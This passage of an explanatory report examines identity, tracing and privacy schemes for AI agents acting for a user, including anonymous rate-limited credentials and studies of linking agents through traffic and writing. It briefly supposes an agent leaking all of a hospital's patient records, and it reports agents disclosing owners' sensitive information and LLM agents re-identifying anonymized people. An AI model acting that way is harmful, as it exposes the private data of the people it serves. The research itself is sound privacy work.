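Law and policy require both agencies to refuse improper requests, but no cryptographic or other technical barrier stops them from granting one, and both belong to the same state. He and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that a scheme requiring several parties to combine cryptographic keys would resist abuse better. They chose the weaker arrangement because the ministry's service already returned anonymous references, and a cryptographic split would have meant rebuilding that national service. Whether such an arrangement is acceptable depends on how well the courts constrain the authorities.

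Each agency may log its own part of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the two logs to check the whole. He et al. point out that an overseer who could do so would also be able to identify people. Alice would not be told that someone had traced her. Neither agency could tell her, because SIC doesn't know her name and the ministry doesn't know about her agent, so the notice would have to come from the legal authority. *Auditable De-anonymization in V2X Communication* sets a stricter requirement for vehicle systems, that users eventually be able to find out whether anyone has unmasked them.

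SIC can also link all of Alice's agents, since they share one pairwise reference. If it obtained the services' records, it could compile a profile of everything her agents had done, and a single order to the ministry would reveal her name. Giving each agent a different reference would prevent this linking, but He and colleagues note that it would complicate both revoking agents and tracing several at once.

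The shared reference lets SIC cut off every agent of one principal without knowing who the principal is, which partly makes up for the shops' inability to ban Alice. SIC may do so only at the formal request of an authorised government agency, but again only procedure stops it from acting without one. He et al. have not settled which agencies qualify or how a principal could appeal.

The claim that nobody can frame an innocent principal rests mainly on the security of the binding process, which involves the ministry only once. A dishonest employee at SIC might later be able to add their own key to Alice's entry, and a trace of that key would then lead to her. Requiring Alice to sign each agent's key would expose the fraud, because the added key would lack her signature. A member's signature on joining a group serves the same purpose in the 2005 model.

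The system's most serious limit for Alice's everyday privacy is that her agent has the same public identifier at every service. Services that compared records could reconstruct her week's activity without asking either agency for anything. He et al. acknowledge that services can build such profiles and that an agent's actions can reveal whom it works for. The system therefore hides the principal from services that have no other way to identify her, but it does not give the agent a separate identity for each task.

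Alice could approximate them by registering a separate agent for each task. The services would see four unrelated addresses, because the proofs hide her personal identifier. But she would have to link each agent herself, which is feasible for four tasks but not for thousands. SIC would also still know that all four agents belonged to one person.

### Whether the system has launched

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built and would open to the public in the third quarter. By early December, there appeared to be no launch announcement or follow-up paper with figures.

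Several other Chinese schemes started in those months and are easy to confuse with this one. In July a first batch of more than 2,000 agent identity codes went out under the GB/Z 185-2026 standard, according to the state television report *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (央视新闻, 2026). In September Xiamen became the second city, after Beijing, to try out an agent-identity network run by CAICT, a government research institute, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, in the financial newspaper 证券时报, announced that the network was open to outside users. CNNIC itself launched another platform with Alibaba Cloud. That platform uses domain names, certificates from two authorities and a tamper-proof log of registrations, according to *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) on the trade site IT168.

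The ministry's half of the system is already in wide use, though for people logging in to apps and not for agents. The ministry reports that by July 2026 the national service had given 40 million people a digital identity and carried out 280 million authentications (公安部网安局, *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年 筑牢数字屏障守护公民个人身份信息安全*, 2026).

For the agent layer, He and colleagues intend to publish how often the authorities trace someone, how much misuse they observe, and at least one frank account of a failure. Some figures may appear only as rough ranges because they are government data. The researchers also commit not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

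### The accountability surface

A trace can start only from an action that left a record. He and colleagues use the term *accountability surface* for the set of an agent's actions that produce a verified record, kept by someone, that ties the action to the agent. Designers can make this set larger or smaller by choosing how often the agent has to prove itself:

| When the agent proves itself | What the service can show later | What the record exposes | When a ban takes effect |
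|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Nothing about which agent acted | Nothing | Never |
| Once per session | That this agent connected | When and how often it connects | At its next session |
| At every call | That this agent made each call | A dated list of its calls | At its next call |
| At every call, with each message signed | Exactly what the agent sent | The same list, with contents the service can prove to others | At its next call |

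Suppose Alice's agent files eight refund claims in one session. With one proof per session, the shop can show that the agent connected, but a court has to trust the shop's own log to link all eight claims to that connection. With one proof per call, the shop has a separate proof for each of the eight calls. If Alice says a claim was for $30 and the shop says $300, proof that her agent made the call may not settle the dispute, but a signature on the message would.

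Signatures have a drawback for honest users too. If the agent sends the clinic a signed message about a medical condition, anyone who obtains the message can prove to others that it is genuine. An unsigned message would be easier to dispute if it leaked.

The Chinese system requires a proof with every call to a service that demands accountability, but a site that only lists prices can accept calls without one. He and colleagues say agents can also sign their messages, but they had not yet confirmed whether agents will do so in practice. Harm that an agent causes outside these channels leaves no such record, so a victim would have to rely on ordinary evidence.

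An agent that made 3,000 verified calls a day would leave over a million records a year with various services, all under the same identifier. He and colleagues describe these records as metadata that courts can demand, and they regard this as the audit feature working as intended. They present the loss of privacy as a tradeoff for stronger attribution, but much of it comes from the stable identifier. A group signature on each of Monday's eight claims would cover the claim's exact text without linking it to the others.

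## The case for limiting abuse with no power to unmask

The shop could write off one false $30 refund claim, but Alice's fraud is serious because her agent files forty. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that bots do harm because they can operate on a scale that people cannot. Posting spam comments, trying out stolen passwords and flooding a site with traffic all depend on that scale. To prevent them, a site only needs to know whether a visitor is still below a limit it has set, not who the visitor is.

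Agents make such limits harder to enforce by the usual means. Sites tell visitors apart by their network addresses and details of their software, but many agents share both because they run the same programs in the same data centres. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that if one customer of an AI platform attacks a site, the site may block all the platform's customers. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attacks, is happy for agents to identify their platform, but it considers identifying each user in the same way an unacceptable privacy risk. Mozilla says many sites now ask visitors for an email address or a login to keep bots out. Sites would have less reason to do this if they could limit each visitor's use without learning who the visitor is.

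Supporters of this position also distrust openers. An opener may behave well for years, but a thief could steal its key, or a new law could extend its use to minor offences. A design without an opener has no such key for anyone to steal or misuse, or for a court to order someone to use. It also doesn't rely on rules to restrain an opener, and people disagree about how well those rules can work. Finally, it leaves shops with less data about people. If a shop stores Alice's encrypted name, a quantum computer might one day decrypt it, while some of the tokens described below contain nothing about her.

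### Privacy Pass tokens

The most widely used tool of this kind is Privacy Pass, which began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the Tor anonymity network from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It relies on *blind signatures*, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it:

1. The agent picks a long random number, the token, and multiplies it by a mask.
2. The issuer checks that Alice has not used up her quota and signs the masked number.
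3. The agent removes the mask, which leaves a valid signature on the token itself.
4. The service checks the signature, makes sure it has not seen this token before, and records it.

A toy example with RSA signatures shows why the issuer cannot recognise the token later. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the secret power 7, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the public power 3. The agent picks the token 5 and the mask 2, and sends the issuer 5 · 2³ = 40, which leaves 7. The issuer, which sees only the 7, returns 7⁷, which leaves 28. The agent divides by 2 to get the token's signature, 14, and the shop confirms that 14³ leaves the token, 5.

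The issuer has seen 7 and 28, and the shop has seen 5 and 14. The issuer would also have seen 7 if the token had been 10 and the mask 16, so it cannot tell from its records which token it signed, even with unlimited computing power. Real systems use 2,048-bit numbers and hash the token first.

The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol* became a standard in June 2024. In a primer also called *Anonymous credentials*, the cryptographer Matthew Green lists Apple, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft and the Brave browser among its users, and estimates that billions of people use it every day, most of them without knowing it.

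For agents, Cloudflare suggests that the AI platform vouch for its users, so that each could get, say, 100 tokens an hour. A platform that was too generous would risk losing the issuer's trust. But issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, and the limit applies to all sites together, because two sites that received the same token could link the visits. Nobody can cancel tokens already issued, either, so if the refund shop noticed the fraud after ten claims, Alice's agent could still use its other ninety tokens there.

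### Separate limits for each site

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) solve the problem of separate limits. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a single credential that its holder can present a fixed number of times in each context, without anyone being able to link the presentations. The method is similar to deriving a pseudonym from a scope, but adds a counter. For use number i, the agent computes a tag by raising H(scope) to the power 1/(k + i), where k is the secret in its credential, and then proves that the tag is correct.

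Suppose the refund shop allows three claims a week, and the scope contains the shop's name and the week. The agent can make three different tags, with i = 0, 1 and 2. A fourth claim would have to repeat one of them, and the shop would reject it without learning whose it was. The gift shop has a different scope, so the agent has a separate allowance there, and its tags look unrelated to those it used at the refund shop.

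The IETF's Privacy Pass working group adopted ARC in October 2025, on condition that cryptographers review it, according to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped because it could not develop an attractive version that would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. Both ARC drafts expired in September.

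Patton (2026) describes the attack in *Late binding with PQ privacy*. A quantum computer could work backwards from each tag to k + i. If a tag from the clinic gave 1,000 and one from the employer gave 1,002, they would almost certainly belong to the same agent, because real values of k have about 76 digits and two agents' values would never be that close by chance. An attacker could collect tags now and link them years later. Scope pseudonyms have the same weakness, as Mayrhofer and colleagues warn.

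### Credits that a site can withhold

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. Schlesinger and Katz (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, build them on a variant of BBS signatures. If Alice's agent has 12 credits and a request costs 5, the payment works as follows:

1. The agent reveals the credential's serial number and the price, but not the balance.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that what remains, 12 − 5 = 7, fits into a fixed number of binary digits, here 0111. If the agent overspent, the result would wrap around to an enormous number that does not fit.
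3. The site checks that the serial number is new. It then signs a credential for the remaining 7 credits with a new serial number, without seeing either.

The drafts call this new credential a "refund". "Change" is a less confusing word when the service is a refund shop.

The agent cannot make another payment from this balance until it receives its change, so a site can cut it off by withholding the change. Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, point out that this limit of one payment at a time also defeats copying. If ten copies of an agent try to spend the same credential, only the first succeeds. The drawback is that an agent with many tasks at one site must do them one at a time or get several credentials.

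ACT is also safe from later quantum attacks on privacy, according to Patton, although a quantum computer could forge credits. However, its standing is weak because both ACT drafts are individual submissions from February 2026 that were due to expire on 17 August, and there appears to be no later version. A third proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would also give web agents anonymous authorisation with rate limits. It was also an individual draft, due to expire on 10 October.

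### Cloudflare's proposal for agents

In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed combining ARC and ACT to manage agent traffic. An agent would hold an ARC credential that it could present once per site. On its first visit to a site, it would exchange that presentation for an ACT credential with a starting balance. The site would then deduct little or nothing for an ordinary request and more for a suspicious one.

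The combination lets a site respond to a pattern of behaviour that it cannot see. The site cannot tell that ten slightly suspicious requests came from the same agent, but each one reduces the same hidden balance, and eventually too little is left for another request. With ARC alone, the site could not ban an agent, because nobody can revoke an ARC credential once it is issued. Cloudflare also considered pairing ARC with a single-use token that the site can decline to renew, but the site would then have to judge from a single request whether to ban the agent.

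Cloudflare also measured the costs. Scaled to 1,000 uses, its figures are:

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Data exchanged per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 300 bytes |
| Privacy Pass with elliptic curves | 99 ms | 57 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 2,008 bytes |

In total, ACT takes the server more than ten times as long as the faster kind of Privacy Pass, but still under two milliseconds per request. An agent that made 3,000 requests a day would use about five seconds of server processing time and 6 megabytes of traffic.

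A more serious restriction is that a site needs the issuer's secret key to verify ARC and ACT credentials, as with the faster kind of Privacy Pass. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could verify are possible but less efficient.

Work on ARC has ended, which leaves the proposal without its first step. Patton describes a possible replacement, in which the agent commits to a random polynomial and uses points on its curve as tags. Just as two points don't determine a parabola, no amount of computing can reconstruct the polynomial if the agent uses fewer points than are needed to determine it. The agent's work grows with the number of uses, so Patton suggests using this method only to open an ACT account at each site, the role Cloudflare gave ARC. The design still lacks a full security analysis.

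Schlesinger, in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens to limit AI agents. Orrù, Tulloch and colleagues, in *SIGMA-RS*, count seven proposals for anonymous credentials at the IETF in two years, and worry that engineers who keep rebuilding the same parts will repeat the same mistakes.

### Limits need something scarce

All these limits fail if Alice can get fresh credentials whenever she wants. An issuer therefore has to tie each credential to something hard to obtain in bulk.

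Apple ties its version of Privacy Pass to its own hardware. Mozilla objects that if many sites adopted this, access to the web would depend on buying an expensive device from one of a few companies. It points out that phone numbers, paid subscriptions and long-standing accounts are scarce too. With Cloudflare, Google and other companies, it is designing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), in which any website can vouch for its users:

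1. An *Anchor*, such as a VPN company with paying subscribers, gives each user a few single-use tokens.
2. The user exchanges one of them for a credential from a *Moderator*, which manages limits for one site or for several. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one.
3. The Moderator adjusts the credential's hidden balance after each visit, or ends it by refusing to return an updated one.

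An agent could use Alice's credentials, and its behaviour would then count against her. Or the company that runs the agent could act as an Anchor. If the refund shop shared a Moderator with other shops, a ban at one would apply at all of them, although none would know whom they had banned. This would restore much of what supporters of stable identifiers want.

Hiding the Anchor prevents the Moderator from giving more access to users with better backing, so in practice every newcomer starts with the access that the weakest Anchor justifies. It also makes a careless Anchor hard to detect. Mozilla proposes collecting encrypted reports from which sites could compute a score for each Anchor without learning which Anchor each user relied on.

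The blog rud.is (2026) predicts that people will farm tokens in bulk. The obvious remedy is to tie tokens to approved hardware, but that approach led to the defeat of an earlier Google proposal. Mozilla would presumably reply that sites can drop any Anchor whose tokens are too easy to farm, but this works only if the scoring works.

PACT is at an early stage. The companies announced it on 22 June 2026 (Constantin, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, 2026), and it was not live at the end of July (Manic, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, 2026). In June, Mozilla had not yet submitted draft specifications and said the whole system needed rigorous analysis.

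### Revealing only those who exceed the limit

An older scheme makes breaking the limit reveal who broke it. Jan Camenisch, Susan Hohenberger and colleagues published it in 2006 under the title *How to Win the Clone Wars*. Each holder gets n numbered slots that refill every period, for instance three a day. When Alice's agent uses a slot, it sends the shop a serial number and a tag

T = pk · F^R.

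Here pk is the public key that the issuer has on file for Alice. The agent computes F and the serial number from a secret seed, the date and the slot number. R is a challenge that differs with every use. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the agent followed the rules.

If the agent files a fourth claim on the same day, it must reuse a slot. The serial number repeats, which alerts the shop, and the shop now has two tags with the same pk and the same F:

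T₁ = pk · F^R₁ and T₂ = pk · F^R₂.

Anyone can recover pk from these. Written with exponents, multiplication becomes addition, so small numbers are enough to show how. Let pk = 17, F = 5, R₁ = 3 and R₂ = 8. Then

T₁ = 17 + 5 · 3 = 32 and T₂ = 17 + 5 · 8 = 57,

and

(R₁ · T₂ − R₂ · T₁) / (R₁ − R₂) = (3 · 57 − 8 · 32) / (3 − 8) = −85 / −5 = 17.

A single tag would not have revealed pk, because the value 32 fits both pk = 17 with F = 5 and pk = 20 with F = 4. An agent that stays within the limit therefore remains anonymous, and no opener has a key that could unmask it. Even with pk, the shop still needs the issuer's register to find Alice's name.

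The scheme suits people better than agents. Two copies of an agent that share a seed could both use slot 1 on the same morning and expose Alice, even though they filed only two honest claims. Restoring an agent from a backup could have the same effect, and an intruder who copied the seed could unmask her at will. Camenisch and colleagues offer a variant that tolerates occasional accidental reuse. Designers of agent systems would probably need either that variant or a single counter shared by all copies.

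A careful fraudster can stay anonymous under the scheme by having an agent file exactly three false claims a day.

### Banning someone nobody can name

Sometimes the shop discovers only later that a claim was false. Patrick Tsang, Man Ho Au and colleagues showed in 2007 how to ban the person responsible without identifying them. In their system, BLAC, the agent leaves a ticket with each claim. The ticket consists of a fresh value R and Rᵗ, where t is the agent's secret. Traceable signatures contain the same kind of pair, but in BLAC nobody has a trapdoor that could match tickets to people. If the claim turns out to be false, the shop adds its ticket to a public block list. Every agent that visits afterwards must prove in zero knowledge that its secret did not produce any ticket on the list, which Alice's agent can no longer do.

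The shop can ban whoever left a ticket, for any reason and without first convincing an authority. But an honest customer whom the shop bans by mistake may have to give up anonymity to complain.

The difficulty is that the work grows in proportion to the list. With 10,000 tickets on the list, each visit requires 10,000 small proofs, and an agent that made 3,000 visits a day would need 30 million. *SNARKBlock*, published by Michael Rosenberg, Mary Maller and Ian Miers in 2022, reduces the service's work so that it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Checking against a million entries would then take roughly 1.5 times as much work as checking against 10,000, instead of 100 times as much. The agent prepares most of its proof in advance and disguises it differently for each visit. Sites can also combine block lists from several sources.

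A ban is a harsh response to one doubtful claim, and *zk-promises* (2025), by Maurice Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, allows milder ones. It lets a service, such as a shop, change an anonymous user's reputation after the user has acted. The agent keeps its own account record, which includes its score and any ban, and leaves a one-time *callback* with each action. Two weeks later, the shop can use the callback to post a message such as "subtract five points". Before the agent acts again, it has to prove that it has checked for such messages and applied them to its record. The shop can therefore give agents with good records a higher limit without recognising any of them.

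### Many identifiers in place of one

The proposals so far concern access to websites. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) proposes replacing numbers such as the US Social Security number, which a person uses for life with employers, banks and hospitals. It argues that AI has made these numbers much more dangerous, because cheap tools can extract them from scanned forms and leaked files and use them to link records, and because a model that has memorised one cannot easily be made to forget it.

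In this design Alice generates a large private set of identifiers, each looking like an ordinary number on a form. She combines them in a *Merkle tree*, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value is left that commits her to the whole set. A coordinator adds this value to a list of valid commitments without seeing the identifiers. Alice could give one identifier to the clinic and another to the employer, and prove to each that it belongs to some valid commitment that the coordinator has not blocked.

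Unlike most anonymous credentials, the design would work with existing paperwork, but it is only a sketch of a protocol. It is also of limited use against fraud, because the proof hides which commitment an identifier belongs to. The coordinator can block a commitment, but could not tell from the refund shop's records alone which one to block.

### ACTA: anonymous agents on Ethereum

A proposal from May 2026 applies similar ideas directly to AI agents. On the Ethereum blockchain, a draft standard called ERC-8004 gives agents public identifiers and reputations. Anyone can see which client rated which agent, and when. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) points out that a trading firm's rivals could work out its strategy from these records. ACTA would add a layer of anonymous credentials on top:

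1. An issuer, such as an audit firm, gives the agent a credential, and the agent records a commitment to it on the blockchain.
2. A service publishes its conditions, for instance an audit score of at least 80 and an operator who is not in a sanctioned country.
3. The agent proves that it meets the conditions. The blockchain records only which conditions it met, an expiry time and a *nullifier*, a one-time number computed from the agent's secret, the service's address and a number for the session.

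The agent could also prove that a real person stands behind it without revealing who. Clients could rate it anonymously but only once each, and the agent could prove that its overall rating exceeds some threshold.

A nullifier works only once, but each new session creates a new one. If the refund shop opened a session for every claim, all forty claims would pass. To enforce a weekly limit, the shop would have to use the same session number all week, as with a weekly scope. Each extra condition also shrinks the anonymity set, and several conditions that are harmless individually could together match only one agent.

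ACTA makes full anonymity the default and leaves out revocation for now. But the proposal acknowledges that a malicious anonymous agent "has no accountability mechanism", and it raises the question of whether a committee of trustees should be able to unmask an agent after proof of abuse.

### Forty false claims and one grave act

Suppose Alice has only one credential and her agent files eight false claims a day for five days. With no limit, the shop loses $1,200. A limit of three a day reduces the loss to $450, and a limit of three a week reduces it to $90. With ACT, the shop could pay each claim at once but hold back the agent's change until after checking that the item left the warehouse. Alice's agent would then get only $30, but an honest customer with two broken items would have to wait to claim for the second. Schlesinger and Meunier already let sites return change late, though they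 intend this for network failures.

So the shop can do without Alice's name if it is willing to lose $30 or $90. It does not get that money back, and Alice faces no penalty beyond losing access. The tools differ in which remedies they leave open:

| Tool | Stopping | Banning | Compensating | Prosecuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | When the tokens run out | No | No | No |
| ARC | At each site's limit | No | No | No |
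| ACT | At once, by withholding change | Yes, if the site acts before returning the change | Only from prepaid credits | No |
| Camenisch and colleagues' slots | At the limit for each period | Those who exceed the limit | Those who exceed the limit | Those who exceed the limit |
| BLAC and SNARKBlock | From the next visit | Yes, even long afterwards | No | No |
| zk-promises | By lowering the score | Yes, even long afterwards | No | No |
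| Palakodety's identifiers | No | Only if the coordinator knows the commitment | No | No |
| ACTA | One use per session number | Not yet | No | No |

Prepaid credits amount to a deposit here, which the shop keeps if the claim proves false. But a customer would have to deposit $30 to recover $30, which makes sense only if the shop checks claims quickly.

Suppose Alice's agent has permission to read a hospital's patient records and publishes all of them in a single request. A rate limit would not have stopped it, because the agent acted only once. A ban would keep it from returning, and few people could afford a deposit large enough to compensate the patients. Investigators could not use the credential to identify Alice, though they might still find her through ordinary evidence, such as payment records or the AI company's logs.

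Mozilla's argument is about abuse by volume and does not apply to this case. The hospital also could not fix the problem afterwards by appointing a committee like the one ACTA's designers are considering. Such a committee can decrypt an agent's identity only if the agent attached it in encrypted form when it acted, so the hospital would have to require the encrypted identity before granting access to the records.

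## Whether per-task identities stay unlinkable in use

Whether or not a scheme has an opener, its privacy proofs cover only the credential. But when Alice's agent visits a service, the service can also log its network address, the time of the visit, the software it runs on, and what it requests. Two services that compare these logs may be able to link the agent's per-task identities without using the credential.

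### What the clinic, the employer and the gift shop can match

Suppose Alice's agent uses a separate, flawless identity for each of her three tasks, the clinic visit, the job application and the gift order. The clinic and the employer can still match their records by her name. The gift order stays unlinkable only if nothing in it can be matched to either of those records.

| Channel | Clinic and employer | Gift shop and either of the others |
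|---|---|---|
| Name | Links them | Links them only if the order includes it |
| Email address or account login | Links them if the agent reuses it | Links them if the receipt goes to the same address |
| Payment | No link, since applying is free | Links the clinic if the same card pays its bill |
| Delivery address | Both probably have her home address | Links them if the parcel goes to her home, but not if it goes straight to a friend |
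| Network address | Links them if the agent runs on her home computer | The same |
| Timing | A weak clue if the agent does both tasks within minutes | The same |
| Disclosed attributes | Add little to her name | Narrow the candidates |
| Agent software | Adds little to her name | Narrows the candidates |
| Writing style | A weak clue | A weak clue, perhaps from the gift message |
| Content of the task | Links them if the application mentions her treatment | Links them if the gift is for a colleague she names |

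Names, logins, cards and home addresses are the most dangerous details, because a single match is enough to link two tasks and a simple database query will find it. An account that Alice opened years ago is itself a stable identifier, so an agent that logs in to it loses whatever privacy the credential provided at that shop. A payment company that handles both the clinic's bill and the gift can also link them, even if the clinic and the shop never exchange records.

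The weaker clues rarely identify anyone individually, but they add up quickly.

### From 10,000 candidates to ten

Suppose 10,000 people hold credentials from the same issuer. The gift shop's log shows which agent software placed the order, its language setting and the delivery region. If a tenth of the holders share each of these and the three are independent, the number of candidates is

10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10.

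A fourth attribute of the same kind would leave about one.

The effect on the guessing game is just as severe. If each attribute has ten equally common values, two holders picked at random will match on all three attributes only once in 1,000 pairs. In all other cases, an observer who knows their attributes can tell them apart, so it guesses correctly 99.95% of the time. This gives the observer an advantage of 0.4995 out of a maximum of 0.5, even though the credential has leaked nothing.

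Real attributes are usually correlated, which helps Alice. If nine-tenths of the people in her region use her language, the language setting leaves 90 candidates rather than ten. Rare values have the opposite effect, since someone with very unusual software might be the only candidate left after one attribute.

What a credential discloses therefore matters a great deal. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. A credential that reveals those three facts is nearly as identifying as one that reveals a name, while a proof that the buyer is over 18 rules out hardly any adults.

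### Tracking cars that change pseudonyms

In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks* (2010), Wiedersheim, Ma and colleagues tested this kind of linking in detail by simulating up to 250 cars on a square kilometre of Boston streets. Each car used a new pseudonym for every message. The attacker could hear all the messages, predicted each car's next position from its speed and direction, and looked for a new message close to that point.

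When cars sent at least one message per second, the attacker followed the average car for about 800 of the 1,000 seconds, or 700 in dense traffic. When cars kept each pseudonym for ten seconds, which is more practical, tracking was almost perfect. Tracking was much harder when the reported positions were off by a metre or two or when cars sent messages less often, but cars need frequent and exact positions to avoid collisions.

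The attacker in this simulation was unusually powerful, but weaker attackers can also be effective. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) describes an experiment with real equipment in which tracking success was 40% with two listening stations and 90% with eight.

Agents don't broadcast a position, so these results apply to them only within a single session. For example, a shop can tell that the agent that put a vase in the basket is the one that paid for it, whatever pseudonyms it uses. The results provide little evidence about whether someone could link an agent's clinic visit on Monday to its gift purchase on Thursday.

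A later simulation is closer to Alice's case, because the attacker observes the cars only intermittently. *How well can your car be tracked*, by Escher, Sontowski and colleagues, simulated a day's traffic in Luxembourg, with 214,315 cars that followed a proposed European scheme for changing pseudonyms. The attacker listened at 200 junctions and tried to match cars leaving one junction with cars arriving at another under a new pseudonym. When the attacker used only place and time, 11.87% of the matches were correct. The messages also contain each car's length and width, and adding these raised the share to 71.12%.

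The attacker reconstructed the whole observed route of 83% of the cars it saw. The attack was somewhat less effective than this figure suggests, because 41% of the cars never changed pseudonyms out of the attacker's sight. Among cars that changed pseudonyms out of its sight twice, it reconstructed 63% of the routes correctly.

Cars also show how much anonymity sets can vary in size. Of 322,359 cars registered in Luxembourg, 99 had a length and width that no other car shared, while 8,703 others were all the same size. An agent's screen size or software version could similarly help link its pseudonyms, because it stays the same from one pseudonym to the next.

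### Recognising agents from their traffic and behaviour

What an observer can learn about an agent depends on where the observer is watching from. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, studied what a website can see. They built a test site, recruited 30 human visitors, and sent six agent systems to the site 30 times each, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A classifier identified the type of visitor 85.7% of the time from the timing of requests alone. Given data on mouse and keyboard behaviour, it made no mistakes.

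From this, the gift shop could learn which company's agent placed the order, but not which of the company's customers sent the agent. All the agents had the same instructions, so the experiment could not show whether two customers' agents behave differently. The agent system is one more attribute of Alice's, and it narrows her anonymity set a lot only if few other people use the same system. Kang and colleagues also found that one feature of the encrypted connection probably reflected the machine the agent ran on rather than the agent itself. An agent on an unusual home server may therefore stand out more than one on a large company's platform.

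*Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a classifier could often identify the model behind a browser agent from its clicks and timing. A classifier trained on one task did poorly on others, though it did well after training on several tasks at the same site. So a clinic's log may be of limited help in recognising the same agent at an employer.

If Alice's agent runs on her home computer, her internet provider already knows whose connection it is, so per-task identities make no difference. The provider only has to work out what the agent is doing. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains for each question. From the list of domains and the timing of visits, their attack recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts, by a measure they designed. Over several sessions,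 it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, and it still worked when the researchers hid 40% of the visits.

If the agent runs on a company's servers, the provider sees only the encrypted connection between Alice and the company, but that connection also leaks information. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that told 50 specialised agents apart with 86.7% accuracy. They then guessed people's occupations from the agents each person used. The right answer was among the top three of 12 categories for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of 49 real ones, compared with about 25% for random guessing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that inferred the topic of 53% of an assistant's encrypted responses from the lengths of the pieces it sent.

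Recent results on identifying agents' tasks from their traffic are mixed. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy in identifying which task a team of agents was working on, compared with 10% by chance. But *ANT* (2026) tested 13 existing methods and found that they often confuse tasks with similar traffic patterns. A clinic booking and a restaurant booking might well produce similar traffic.

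These studies identify a system, a model, a task or a type of user, but none tested whether an observer can tell that two tasks at different services came from the same person.

### Matching people by what they write

Lermen and colleagues tested something like this, though with people's accounts on discussion sites rather than agents. They used language models to summarise what each account revealed about its owner, search for similar profiles, compare the best candidates, and estimate how likely each match was to be right. To check the results, they took accounts that their owners had publicly linked and removed the links, or split one person's posts into two artificial accounts.

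| What they matched | Candidates | People correctly matched when 99% of matches were right |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| One person's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| One person's Reddit posts, with a year's gap between them | 10,000 | About a third |

An older method based on structured data scored 0.1% on the first test. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, the new figures probably overstate the danger to careful users, because people who link their accounts publicly may not have been trying to hide.

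The film forum results are perhaps the best evidence for per-task identities. When the researchers allowed 10% of matches to be wrong, they found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A per-task identity limits the text under each pseudonym. One gift order reveals about as much of Alice's taste as a comment on one film, while years of orders under one pseudonym would reveal far more. This advantage disappears if another channel, such as a reused email address, links the orders first.

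A single task can also contain enough information to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists about their work. It correctly identified nine of them, as far as the researchers could verify, and named the wrong person twice. Even without a name, a job application is at least as detailed as such an interview.

The company that runs Alice's agent may see all of her tasks, so it has more information to combine. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), researchers gave an agent with web access 30 ChatGPT conversations from which they had removed names and email addresses. The agent combined clues such as a workplace, a rough location and dates, and named a specific person. The experiment shows that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed, because nobody knew which conversations came from the same user.

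In all these cases people wrote the text themselves, while Alice's agent writes for her. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, with their owners' posts on X. Of 43 features of topic, values, mood and style, 37 correlated significantly between agents and owners, but the median correlation was only about 0.07. An owner's habits thus account for less than 1% of the variation in a typical feature, which makes writing style a poor way to link an agent to its principal.

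Agents' own disclosures are a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents they studied on Moltbook had revealed sensitive information about their owners, such as their work, health or finances. Moltbook encourages agents to chat, so the rate would presumably be lower in a shop's checkout form. But if an agent tells the gift shop that Alice needs the parcel before her operation, it has linked two of her tasks, even if no attacker was trying to connect them.

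### What the defences cost and who sees the traffic

Most of these leaks have a partial remedy, but many of the remedies move the information to somebody else.

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | Who can still see the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay, such as a VPN | Alice's network address, from the services | Some delay, and some sites block relays | The relay operator sees her address and every site |
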